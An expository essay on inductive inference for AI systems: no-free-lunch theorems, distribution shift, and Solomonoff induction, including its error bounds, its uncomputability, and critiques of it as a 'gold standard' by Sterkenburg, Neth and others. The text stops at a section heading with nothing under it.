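# Approximating ideal inductive inference in AI systems, and how such systems predict in unfamiliar environments

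## Why data alone do not settle what happens in a new environment

Inductive inference means drawing conclusions about unseen cases from seen ones, where logic alone does not guarantee the conclusions. Unlike a proof in geometry, a weather forecast or a diagnosis can turn out wrong even if every observation behind it was correct. Machine learning is inductive inference by computer. Engineers show a system some examples, and the system then has to give answers for cases it has not seen. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that most such problems can be restated as predicting how a sequence continues. For example, sorting photographs into classes becomes predicting the next item in the sequence photograph, label, photograph, label, photograph.

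A learner's environment is whatever process produces its observations, including the responses to its own actions. AI systems often learn in some environments and then work in others, where their predictions must depend on something besides the data. Solomonoff induction, one theory of ideal prediction, weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. No computer can do this, but researchers have built systems that approximate it. A small example shows why a learner needs some preference of this kind.

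### Three observations, nineteen answers

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8, and 11 at 11. What does it return at 0?

Most people would guess 0, from the function $f_1(x) = x$. But take

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

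with arithmetic modulo 19, so that counting starts again at 0 after 18. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the three observations as well as $f_1$ does. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, and $f_2$ gives 9. Because 19 is prime, the product vanishes nowhere else, and the two functions disagree at all sixteen remaining inputs.

These two candidates are among $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit the data, since a function can take any of nineteen values at each of the sixteen unseen inputs. If the value at 0 is fixed at 7, say, fifteen inputs remain free, which leaves $19^{15}$ functions. The same count holds for every other value at 0. So whatever a learner predicts at 0 from the three observations, it is wrong for eighteen in nineteen of the functions that could have produced them. In general, with $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ inputs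 already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give any chosen output at any chosen unseen input. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, and the counting alone proves it.

One could object that $f_2$ is contrived and that a sensible learner would never consider it. Learning theory makes this objection more precise using the hypothesis class, which is the set of explanations a learner can consider. The straight lines $a_1x + a_0$ modulo 19 form a class of 361 functions, and only $f_1$ fits the data. The polynomials up to degree three form a class of 130,321, of which nineteen fit, and each of these gives a different value at 0. Small classes look safer because a learner that finds a good fit in one has probably not found it by accident, and will probably do about as well on new examples from the same source.

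But $f_2$ also belongs to small classes. There are also 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, and only $f_2$ among them fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that choosing this class feels like cheating, since they built it after looking at the data. But if $f_2$ is the true function, a learner using this odd class succeeds and one using straight lines fails. Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class, but no way to identify which one contains the true function. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't work as a general rule either, because it fails for the function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten, even though that function is easy to describe in a few words. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one explanation over another that fits equally well, and here that bias alone determines whether the learner predicts 0 or 9.

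### Priors, and the one that never learns

Bayesian statistics makes the bias explicit in the prior, the weights that the learner gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data. After an observation, the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The new weights are called the posterior.

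Suppose a learner considers only three hypotheses: $f_1$ with weight 1/2, $f_2$ with weight 1/4, and "always 4" with weight 1/4. The observation at 4 changes no weights, since all three predicted it. The observation at 8 eliminates "always 4", and rescaling leaves $f_1$ with 2/3 and $f_2$ with 1/3. The observation at 11 changes no weights, since both remaining hypotheses predicted it. Averaging by weight, the learner now gives probability 2/3 to the value 0 at input 0, and 1/3 to the value 9. The two-to-one ratio between $f_1$ and $f_2$ comes from the prior, and no observation on which they agree can change it.

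Log loss, a common way to score such predictions, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. In base 2, the loss is $-\log_2(2/3)$, or about 0.58 bits, if the value at 0 turns out to be 0, and about 1.58 bits if it is 9. If the value is 5, to which this learner gave no probability, the loss is infinite.

A learner that wants to avoid bias might start with the same weight on every one of the $19^{19}$ functions. After the three observations, its posterior is uniform over the $19^{16}$ that fit, and by the count above it gives probability 1/19 to each value at 0, for a log loss of about 4.25 bits. It remembers the values it has observed but does not generalise from them, so its loss is the same at every new input, even after it has seen the function return seventeen of the nineteen inputs unchanged.

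Ebtekar and colleagues restate this as a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function. Each day it receives one input and survives only if its output equals that input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gives the correct output for those three. If the first generation contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen lives through the fourth day. Selection improves on chance only if the right functions were already overrepresented in the first generation.

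### Learning from earlier tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of people's preferences does not by itself justify a preference for $f_1$, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of tasks. Suppose a learner sees the first $m$ tasks in a list of $N$ in full, where each task is one of the $k^n$ functions from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs. We can treat a task's position in the list as the input and the function at that position as the output. Then $k^{(N-m)n}$ lists agree with what the learner has seen, and each possible function comes next in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them. Even a learner that has met a thousand tasks, all of them $f_1$, therefore has no logical ground for expecting $f_1$ next. It needs a bias about how tasks follow one another, and it cannot have got that bias from the tasks alone.

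This bears on in-context learning, in which a network adapts to a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For example, a language model might be given a text that lists the pairs 4 and 4, 8 and 8, and 11 and 11, followed by a single 0. If it continues with 0, it has picked up the rule from that text. It gained this ability by training on earlier texts, which are earlier tasks, so the count applies to the model as well. Some of its success on a new kind of task must come from the network's design and the way its makers trained it.

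### How much the theorems prove

The computer scientist David Wolpert, whose papers in the 1990s made the no-free-lunch theorems well known, drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a learner that predicts on each of three mornings whether its breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners (one for each way of answering every possible past). Each learner makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, a learner that predicts the past will continue therefore scores no better than one that predicts it will reverse.

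The weak point is the phrase "on average", which counts every history equally. That amounts to assuming that past mornings carry no information about future ones, in which case learning is impossible and all learners naturally do equally badly. Wolpert answered that one can drop the uniform weighting, because as many priors favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this count weights all priors equally, and that Wolpert needs to justify doing so. They still accept the weaker statement that for any rule that goes from data alone to conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and some other rule does well. That seems right. The objection does not affect the count for the modulo-19 function, which uses no probabilities, but that count proves only that the data do not determine the choice, not that every choice is equally sensible.

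Their solution is to treat many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user supplies. One can then justify an algorithm relative to that class. This is a good account of a scientist who knows something about the problem. It helps less with a general-purpose system, because nobody picks a new hypothesis class for each new task.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, respond by arguing that real datasets are far more compressible than random data. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Almost every string of random bits is close to incompressible. The chance that a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most about one in a million. The researchers trained neural networks on tables and images, then used each network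 to compress the labels, including the compressed network and the decoding program in the total size. On most of the datasets, the total was far shorter than the plain list of labels, which all but rules out labels drawn uniformly at random.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the finding but ask which programming language should be used to measure complexity, since the result depends on that choice. They also ask why future data should be compressible. If the reason is that data have been compressible so far, the argument is itself another case of learning from earlier tasks. Goldblum and colleagues explain well why learning has worked, but their explanation does not yet guarantee that it will work in the next environment.

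### Three ways for an environment to be new

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the data a system meets in use. In the mildest kind, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast are unfamiliar.

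In a concept shift, the rule relating inputs to outputs, $p(y|x)$, changes while the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, stays the same. If the modulo-19 function starts to return $x+1$ tomorrow, a learner that has seen all nineteen inputs has no advantage over one that has seen three. Usage of the term varies, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also applies it to the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

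The textbook division handles badly a case between these two, where the training data fit two rules that give different answers in the new environment. Measuring a concept shift means comparing the old rule with the new one. But as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the training distribution does not determine the old rule in a region where training inputs never fall. One can assign the rule any values there without altering that distribution, so the size of the "change" in that region is arbitrary. The three observations therefore do not determine whether $f_2(0) = 9$ was a new input under the old rule or a new rule.

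Chen and Xia repair the measure by pairing each new input with nearby training inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. This gives a definite number, but it needs labels from the new environment. Someone also has to choose a distance to decide which inputs count as near, and the bias now enters through that choice.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a practical example of the undecided case, in which image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If every water bird in training appears over water, "label the bird" and "label the background" fit the data equally well, but they disagree about a duck in a field. They also coin the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, then training on safe responses was equally training on saferous ones. The word adapts a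 puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date therefore supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle rather than David Hume's older argument about induction, which computer scientists often claim they formalise. Goodman's riddle is certainly the better fit for the undecided case, because even someone sure that patterns continue would still have to decide which of several patterns to continue.

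### What "generalises correctly" can mean

In the most natural sense, a learner generalises correctly if its predictions match the true environment. Results of this kind can be proved under an assumption about the environment, for example that some computable process generates the data. In that case, the expected loss of a predictor that weighs all programs is only a limited number of bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the process. This limit grows with the length of the shortest description of the process. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this result but think it weak, because the world may not have a short description.

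The alternative is to ask that a learner do nearly as well as any available method, whatever the environment. Take the three-hypothesis learner as an example. If $f_1$ is true, the learner's penalties at 4, 8, 11 and 0 are 0, 0.415, 0 and 0.585 bits. They add up to exactly one bit, which is $-\log_2(1/2)$, because $f_1$ started with weight 1/2. If $f_2$ is true, the total is two bits, because $f_2$ started with weight 1/4. If the value at 0 is 5, the learner's penalty is infinite, but so is that of every hypothesis in its class, so it still does as well as any method available to it.

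The answer then depends on what counts as available. Ebtekar and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends "meta-induction", a strategy of following whichever accessible methods have the best record so far. They note that in the modulo-19 example, it is easy to write a program that settles on $f_1$ after a single observation. A program that singles out $f_2$ before seeing all three observations would need equivalent information written into its code. So $f_1$ is accessible in a way that $f_2$ is not. They build on this difference with an oracle version of Solomonoff induction, which has access to everything the learner already has.

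Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, counts Schurz's meta-induction as one of many "free lunches" that exploit correlations between the errors of different learners. He also objects that the prior he attributes to Schurz conflicts with much of statistical physics. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that his method is not tied to any particular prior. If so, the objection from physics does not apply to his method, but keeping up with the best available method still helps little when every available method is poor.

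The same prediction can fail one standard and meet the other. A classifier that calls the duck in the field a land bird has failed to match the true environment, but it may have done as well as an ideal predictor could have with the same photographs. If an ideal predictor would have relied on the bird itself, a better algorithm might do so too. If the ideal predictor would also have relied on the background, Ebtekar and colleagues place the flaw outside the algorithm, and the remedy is to identify and supply what people know about ducks that the photographs left out.

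## Solomonoff induction: prediction by weighing all programs

A Bayesian learner with three hypotheses incurs an infinite loss when all three are false. One remedy is to include every pattern that a computer could produce among the hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a predictor in 1964. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. Rathmanner and Hutter connect the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. The prior partly follows both by giving every program some weight and short programs the most.

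### From program lengths to predictions

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print $x$ and stop. A million bits of 010101... have a very low complexity because a short loop prints them. Choosing a different universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, which can be large.

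The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The weights $2^{-\text{length}}$ then add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. Now suppose that we feed the computer coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance that the flips spell out a particular 5-bit program is 1/32. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

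$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Prediction is then ordinary conditioning. Having seen $x$, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next. This is Solomonoff induction.

One can also write $M$ as a mixture over processes that involve chance:

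$$M(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability that process $\nu$ assigns to $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The two formulas agree up to a constant factor, and the second is easier to use in proofs.

### Three programs and sixteen bits

Suppose there are only three hypotheses. On our chosen computer, "repeat 01" takes 5 bits, "01 eight times, then only 1s" takes 12 bits, and a fair coin takes 3 bits. (The coin's program copies the rest of its random input to the output.) The learner then sees 0101010101010101.

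| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability of the sixteen bits | Posterior | Bit 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.992 | 0 |
| 01 eight times, then only 1s | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/65,536 | 0.00006 | 0 or 1 |

The coin program starts with about 80% of the total weight because it is the shortest. Each observed bit halves that weight, while "repeat 01" keeps all of its own. The two programs have equal weight after two bits, and after sixteen the coin program's weight is negligible by comparison.

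The other two hypotheses assigned probability 1 to every bit so far, so the ratio of their weights is still the prior ratio of 128 to 1, because the longer program has seven extra bits ($2^7 = 128$). The learner therefore assigns a probability of about 0.992 to a 0 at bit 17.

If bit 17 is 1, the learner's log loss at that step is about 7.0 bits. The 1 rules out "repeat 01", and the learner then gives a probability of 0.998 to another 1. If the 12-bit program is the true one, the losses are 2.3 bits over the first sixteen symbols, 7.0 bits on the seventeenth and less than 0.01 bits over the rest. The total of 9.3 bits is below 12, the length of the true program. The full predictor's total loss has the same kind of limit.

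### Programs that fall silent

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) described four models of prediction. One assigns each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) print it. He acknowledged in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970. Levin's framework uses machines that read a stream of input and write a stream of output, and never change a symbol once they have written it.

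Such a machine may print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing another. Suppose that a fourth program, 10 bits long, prints the same sixteen bits as above and then falls silent. It adds to the weight of the sixteen bits but not to the weight of either continuation. The probabilities for bit 17 become about 0.962 for a 0 and 0.008 for a 1, and the remaining 0.030 belongs to no symbol at all. In general,

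$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x),$$

whereas a true probability measure would satisfy this with equality. Mathematicians call a function with this weaker property a semimeasure.

The silent programs are included because no computer can list exactly the programs that keep printing. Levin admitted all programs, which gave him a class that a computer can list and that contains its own universal mixture. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running every program for longer and longer and adding a program's weight once its output begins with $x$. Sterkenburg regards the semimeasure mainly as a formal device for getting this result, and doubts that the missing probability has a natural interpretation.

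### Why the total error stays finite

Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the data, and assume that a program can compute its probabilities. Then the mixture has a term for $\mu$. Since no term is negative, the whole sum is at least as large as that one term, so for every string $x$

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

This property, called dominance, does most of the work. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

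$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

and the right-hand side does not depend on the length of $x$.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm on the left splits into a sum with one term per step. (The empty string can have $M$ below one, which only makes the sum smaller.) Now average each term over the outcomes that $\mu$ would produce. The result is the relative entropy between the two predictions, and a standard inequality shows that this is never smaller than the squared difference between their probabilities, summed over the possible symbols $a$. Letting the number of steps grow without limit gives Solomonoff's theorem of 1978:

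$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before step $t$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over histories drawn from $\mu$.

For a process with $K(\mu) = 1{,}000$ bits, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 693. A step on which both of $M$'s probabilities (for 0 and for 1) are off by 0.1 contributes 0.02 to this total, so the expected number of steps with errors at least that large is at most about 34,700. If the process is deterministic, the total log loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each step on which $M$ gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so there can be at most 1,000 such steps.

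For binary data, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider this the best one can expect, since each step can reveal only one bit about the environment. They also explain why it helps to weigh all programs instead of following the shortest one that fits. When a predictor that weighs all programs makes an error, it eliminates about half of the environments (by weight). A predictor that follows one program may eliminate only that program, so it can make exponentially more errors.

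The first half of the derivation does not assume that $\mu$ is true, so $\mu$ can be any computable predictor. On every sequence, $M$'s total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. $M$ therefore meets the second standard of correct generalisation, doing nearly as well as any available method, where the available methods are all computable predictors. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an online encyclopedia entry, points out that the mixture even contains an exact copy of the reader trying to guess the next bit. If a human being is computable, $M$'s total loss therefore exceeds the reader's by at most a fixed number of bits. But a program for a human being would be enormous, so this bound is far too loose to be of practical interest.

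### When the environment changes midway

Suppose the data follow rule A for $l$ steps and rule B afterwards. The theorem covers this case because A followed by B is itself a single process. A program for it can be built by joining programs for A, B and the number $l$. The mixture included that program from the start, so the total error is still finite.

Someone who puts a trained system to work cares less about the total than about the errors still to come. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound for these. Let $x$ be the history so far, of length $l$, and let $y$ be any continuation. Then, up to an additive constant,

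$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{M(y\mid x)} \le K(\mu\mid x) + K(l).$$

The left-hand side is the log loss of $M$ on the continuation minus the log loss of predicting with $\mu$ itself. The conditional complexity $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ given the history $x$ as input.

A stream that repeats the same 512-by-512 colour image shows why an error bound should take the history into account. If the image looks like random noise, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors, though any reasonable predictor would expect another copy after seeing a few. The new bound uses the history, so its limit on future errors is a constant after the first image, because a program that can read that image needs only a few more bits to describe the rest of the stream.

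The program also only needs to describe $\mu$ from the present moment on. If the environment changes from rule A to rule B, the bound is therefore the number of bits needed to describe B given everything seen under A, plus $K(l)$ for the moment of the change. The first term is small if B is the same game as A with two buttons swapped, but if the two have nothing in common, the predictor has to learn B from scratch. So Solomonoff induction transfers what it has learned only to the extent that the old data shorten the description of the new environment.

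The $K(l)$ term reflects a real loss in prediction when the data change suddenly. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence of $l$ zeros followed by 1s forever. Just before the change, the data are identical to the start of an endless string of zeros. The first 1 could arrive after any number of zeros, and these possibilities exclude one another, so their probabilities must sum to at most one. $M$ therefore gives the change at step $l$ a probability of at most about $2^{-K(l)}$. For most numbers near a million, $K(l)$ is at least about 20 bits, and it is never more than about 40 plus a constant. After about a million zeros, an ideal predictor would thus typically give odds of a million to one or longer against the change just before it happens. High confidence at that point is no evidence that the environment will stay the same. The 7.0 bits lost at bit 17 in the three-program example were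 the same kind of loss.

Chernov and colleagues also found a finer bound that does not grow with the length of the history. It replaces $K(l)$ with a term that depends on how atypical the history is for $\mu$. It also uses a stricter conditional complexity, under which a program that recovers $\mu$ from a history must recover the same $\mu$ from every continuation of that history. This prevents a program from using the length of the history as the time of the change, which the ordinary definition allows. For a sequence that endlessly repeats $n$ zeros and a 1, the finer bound after the first block is about $K(K(n))$, far below the cruder bound's $K(n)$, because the first block shows how long the others will be. When the history contains only zeros, the finer bound is no better than the cruder one, because nothing in the zeros shows when the first 1 will come.

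### Timing and cost

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For simple classes of independent, identically distributed data, the error after $n$ observations is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Chernov and colleagues note that $M$ is too general for useful statements of this kind about particular times. An environment may behave simply for a billion steps and then do something that causes most of the total error, just as one step accounted for 7.0 of the 9.3 bits in the example. A good record therefore shows that little error has accumulated so far, but a user who doesn't know $K(\mu)$ cannot tell how much more error the bound allows.

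The bound also does not limit how much harm a single error can do in practice. A version for decisions assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. Regret is the extra loss compared with a decision-maker who knows $\mu$, and half the sum of the squared regrets is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in expectation. Suppose that the possible losses include getting wet and a disaster a million times worse. Scaled to fit this range, the disaster counts as 1 and getting wet as a millionth. With $K(\mu) = 1{,}000$, the bound then allows about 1,386 disasters, though they need not happen.

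The bound also depends on the learner seeing the actual outcome. If the learner in the repeated-image example never sees the image and finds out only whether its guess was right, it may have to try every possible image, making about $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors instead of $K(\mu)$. This seriously limits an agent that learns from rewards, although Chernov and colleagues show that seeing the image once reduces the number of errors to a constant.

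Finally, the theorem averages over the histories that $\mu$ would produce. After a history that is very untypical of $\mu$, $M$ may predict $\mu$'s next outcome badly, and along some sequences the error keeps growing with $K(l)$. Such histories are improbable under $\mu$, so they hardly affect the average. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a system whose training data happened to be unrepresentative.

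### Why no computer can make these predictions

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's simplified version shows that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

For any computable predictor $p$, there is a computable sequence that $p$ predicts no better than a coin toss would. We can build it one bit at a time by computing the probabilities that $p$ gives to 0 and 1 after the bits so far, then appending the bit to which $p$ gives a lower probability (or 0 if there is a tie). The sequence is computable because $p$ is. Since $p$ never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that runs the same procedure has zero loss.

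For the three-program learner, the construction starts the sequence with 1, because the learner gives 0 a probability of about 0.60 at the first step. That eliminates both patterns that start with 01 and leaves only the coin. Every later step is a tie, so the sequence continues 0, 0, 0 and so on. The learner keeps giving each 0 a probability of one half forever, even though the pattern is obvious.

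$M$ succeeds on the sequence on which $p$ fails, because that sequence has a program only slightly longer than $p$. If that program takes 10,000 bits, $M$'s total loss on the sequence is at most 10,000 bits, whereas $p$'s loss reaches that figure by step 10,000 and keeps growing. Since $M$ succeeds on every computable sequence and no computable predictor can, $M$'s predictions are not computable.

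$M(x)$ can be approximated from below, but its predictions cannot. Each prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and a ratio can rise or fall as both approximations improve. Sterkenburg proves the impossibility with a similar construction. If a computer could approximate the predictions from below, it could write 1s until the approximation shows that $M$ gives another 1 a probability above one half, then write a single 0, and repeat. Because the resulting sequence is computable, $M$'s total loss on it must be finite. But $M$ gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which makes the total infinite. So although a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right prediction, it has no general way of knowing how close the current guess is. Cutting off every program after a fixed number of steps does make the predictions computable, but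 Putnam's construction then yields a sequence that the shortened version fails to predict.

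## Whether Solomonoff induction can serve as an ideal to approximate

Solomonoff induction could be a useful standard even though no computer can make its predictions. Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his theory could be a "gold standard" for systems that perform induction. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view with a comparison to chess. A player could in principle choose perfect moves by following every line of play to the end of the game. There are far too many lines to follow, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate which side is winning. Deep Blue did this well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that for practical purposes, a calculation that no computer can finish differs little from one that would take far too long.

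The usual way to approximate the ideal is to limit the length of the programs and the number of steps each may run. As the limits rise, the approximation approaches the full definition. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of $n$ bits a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. It competes with any short, fast predictor, but this takes roughly a million times the predictor's running time if the predictor is 20 bits long, and about $10^{30}$ times if it is 100 bits long. Levin proposed measuring a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 100-bit program that runs for $2^{50}$ steps and a 140-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps then both measure 150.

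So more computation does bring a learner closer to the definition. The chess comparison also suggests that a learner closer to the definition predicts better, which the critics dispute.

### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. In the earlier three-program example, "repeat 01" took 5 bits and "01 eight times, then only 1s" took 12. We can build another universal computer that swaps these two programs but is otherwise the same. After the same sixteen bits, a learner that follows Solomonoff's method exactly gives a probability of 0.992 to a 0 at bit 17 if it uses the first computer, and 0.992 to a 1 if it uses the second.

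This works for any finite set of predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend the theory, acknowledge that a universal prior can distribute its probability over the sequences of any fixed length in any way. They add that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the sequences the prior favours.

Defenders usually reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Each universal computer can run the other's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreters are 1,000 bits long, the two learners' total log losses differ by at most about 1,000 bits on any sequence. After a million symbols, that is at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol. If a computable process generates the data, the two learners' predictions also converge with probability one. In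 the swapped example, a 0 at bit 17 adds about 7 bits to the second learner's loss, and from then on its predictions agree with the first learner's.

Sterkenburg points out that this reply depends on whether we fix the computers or the data first. If we fix two computers and then collect data, the computers' average losses per symbol converge. If we fix the data and then choose the computers, the difference can be as large as we like. For example, after seventeen bits of 01 repeated, we can pick a third computer with a very short program for "01 nine times, then only 1s". Even if we fix the computers in advance, two such learners never come to agree on some sequences, although no computable process is at all likely to produce those sequences.

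Rathmanner and Hutter think that background knowledge largely removes the problem. If the learner reads all of existing science before the sequence it has to predict, its history is long, and most computers would lead to similar predictions. This helps if someone chose the computer without looking at the science. But a person can still find a computer that leads to any chosen prediction about what follows that history. Excluding such a computer requires a definition of which computers are natural, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that people have trouble agreeing on one.

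### What a computable approximation gives up

Solomonoff induction's main merit is what Sterkenburg calls universal reliability. Its predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability one, whatever computable process generates the data. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor has this property, so every approximation a computer can run lacks it.

A learner that tries to keep the property by improving its approximation as the data come in, with more time for each new prediction, still has to stop calculating at some point and make a prediction. Sterkenburg notes that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, a computer cannot carry out the procedure.

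The chess comparison is misleading. A chess program that searches one move deeper still doesn't play perfectly, but a complete search is finite, and existing computers can finish it in simple endgames. By contrast, no amount of computation gives a learner universal reliability or a large fraction of it. A larger approximation can learn more processes, but that helps only if the process it encounters is one of them.

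### Neth's dilemma

Defenders answer the first objection by saying that different universal priors converge, and the second by saying that computers can approximate these priors. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these answers conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

Putnam's construction shows that two approximations of Solomonoff induction can disagree forever, even on the same computer. Suppose learner A runs every program of up to 20 bits for up to a million steps per symbol. There are about two million such programs, so each prediction takes up to about two trillion steps. The construction builds a sequence on which A never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Suppose a longer program generates this sequence, and learner B has limits high enough to include that program.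 The probability B gives to the correct bit then approaches one, so its predictions continue to differ from A's by at least about one half.

Defenders then have to choose between computable approximations and convergence. If they recommend computable approximations, they can no longer say that the influence of the initial choices disappears as data accumulate, so predictions continue to depend on a subjective choice of programming language. If they insist on convergence, they have to accept that the theory concerns predictions that nobody can make. Neth claims only that the usual defence needs both computable approximations and convergence, not that either position is incoherent.

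The dilemma is less severe when the learner's hypotheses include the truth. Two mixtures that both contain the process generating the data will converge to its probabilities, and therefore to each other. Two learners can keep disagreeing only if at least one is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. But misspecification is hard to rule out for a system that will work in environments its designers did not foresee.

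### Any computable method is an approximation

Sterkenburg separates two claims people make when they call Solomonoff induction a "gold standard". The descriptive claim is that progress in machine learning consists of getting closer to Solomonoff induction, and the normative claim is that researchers should try to get closer.

He thinks the descriptive claim is empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of computer. For example, we can design a universal computer on which the program 0 runs a method that always expects the past to reverse, while every other program must start with a 1 followed by 999 zeros. The computer is still universal, since it can run any ordinary program with those 1,000 bits added to the front. With unlimited resources, the Solomonoff predictor for this computer is universally reliable. But if we allow only programs shorter than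 1,000 bits, the approximation contains only the method that expects reversals.

A defender can object that nobody would choose such a computer. Sterkenburg replies that the theory justifies all universal priors equally, by their reliability in the limit, and so gives no reason to avoid that computer. An argument for a more natural computer has to come from outside the theory, and it will closely resemble an argument for a particular inductive bias.

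Sterkenburg finds the normative claim almost as weak. A researcher wants to know which of two practical methods will predict better on the data available, but the theory compares only methods that nobody can run. Without the guarantee in the limit, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Adding a preference for simple hypotheses does not help until someone specifies which descriptions count as short. Sterkenburg recommends that researchers instead think hard about which bias their algorithm has and when that bias is appropriate.

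He also doubts that the theory supports Ockham's razor. The proof of reliability relies on dominance, which requires only that every process have some positive weight, so we could give a long program more weight than a short one without losing convergence. This is correct, but the weights still affect how much the learner loses before its predictions converge. The mixture can lose up to $-\log_2 w$ bits more than a process with weight $w$. Since the weights sum to at most one, at most 1,024 processes can have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or more. Any prior must therefore favour a few processes over the rest, and the theory does not specify which ones.

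### Everything the learner can access

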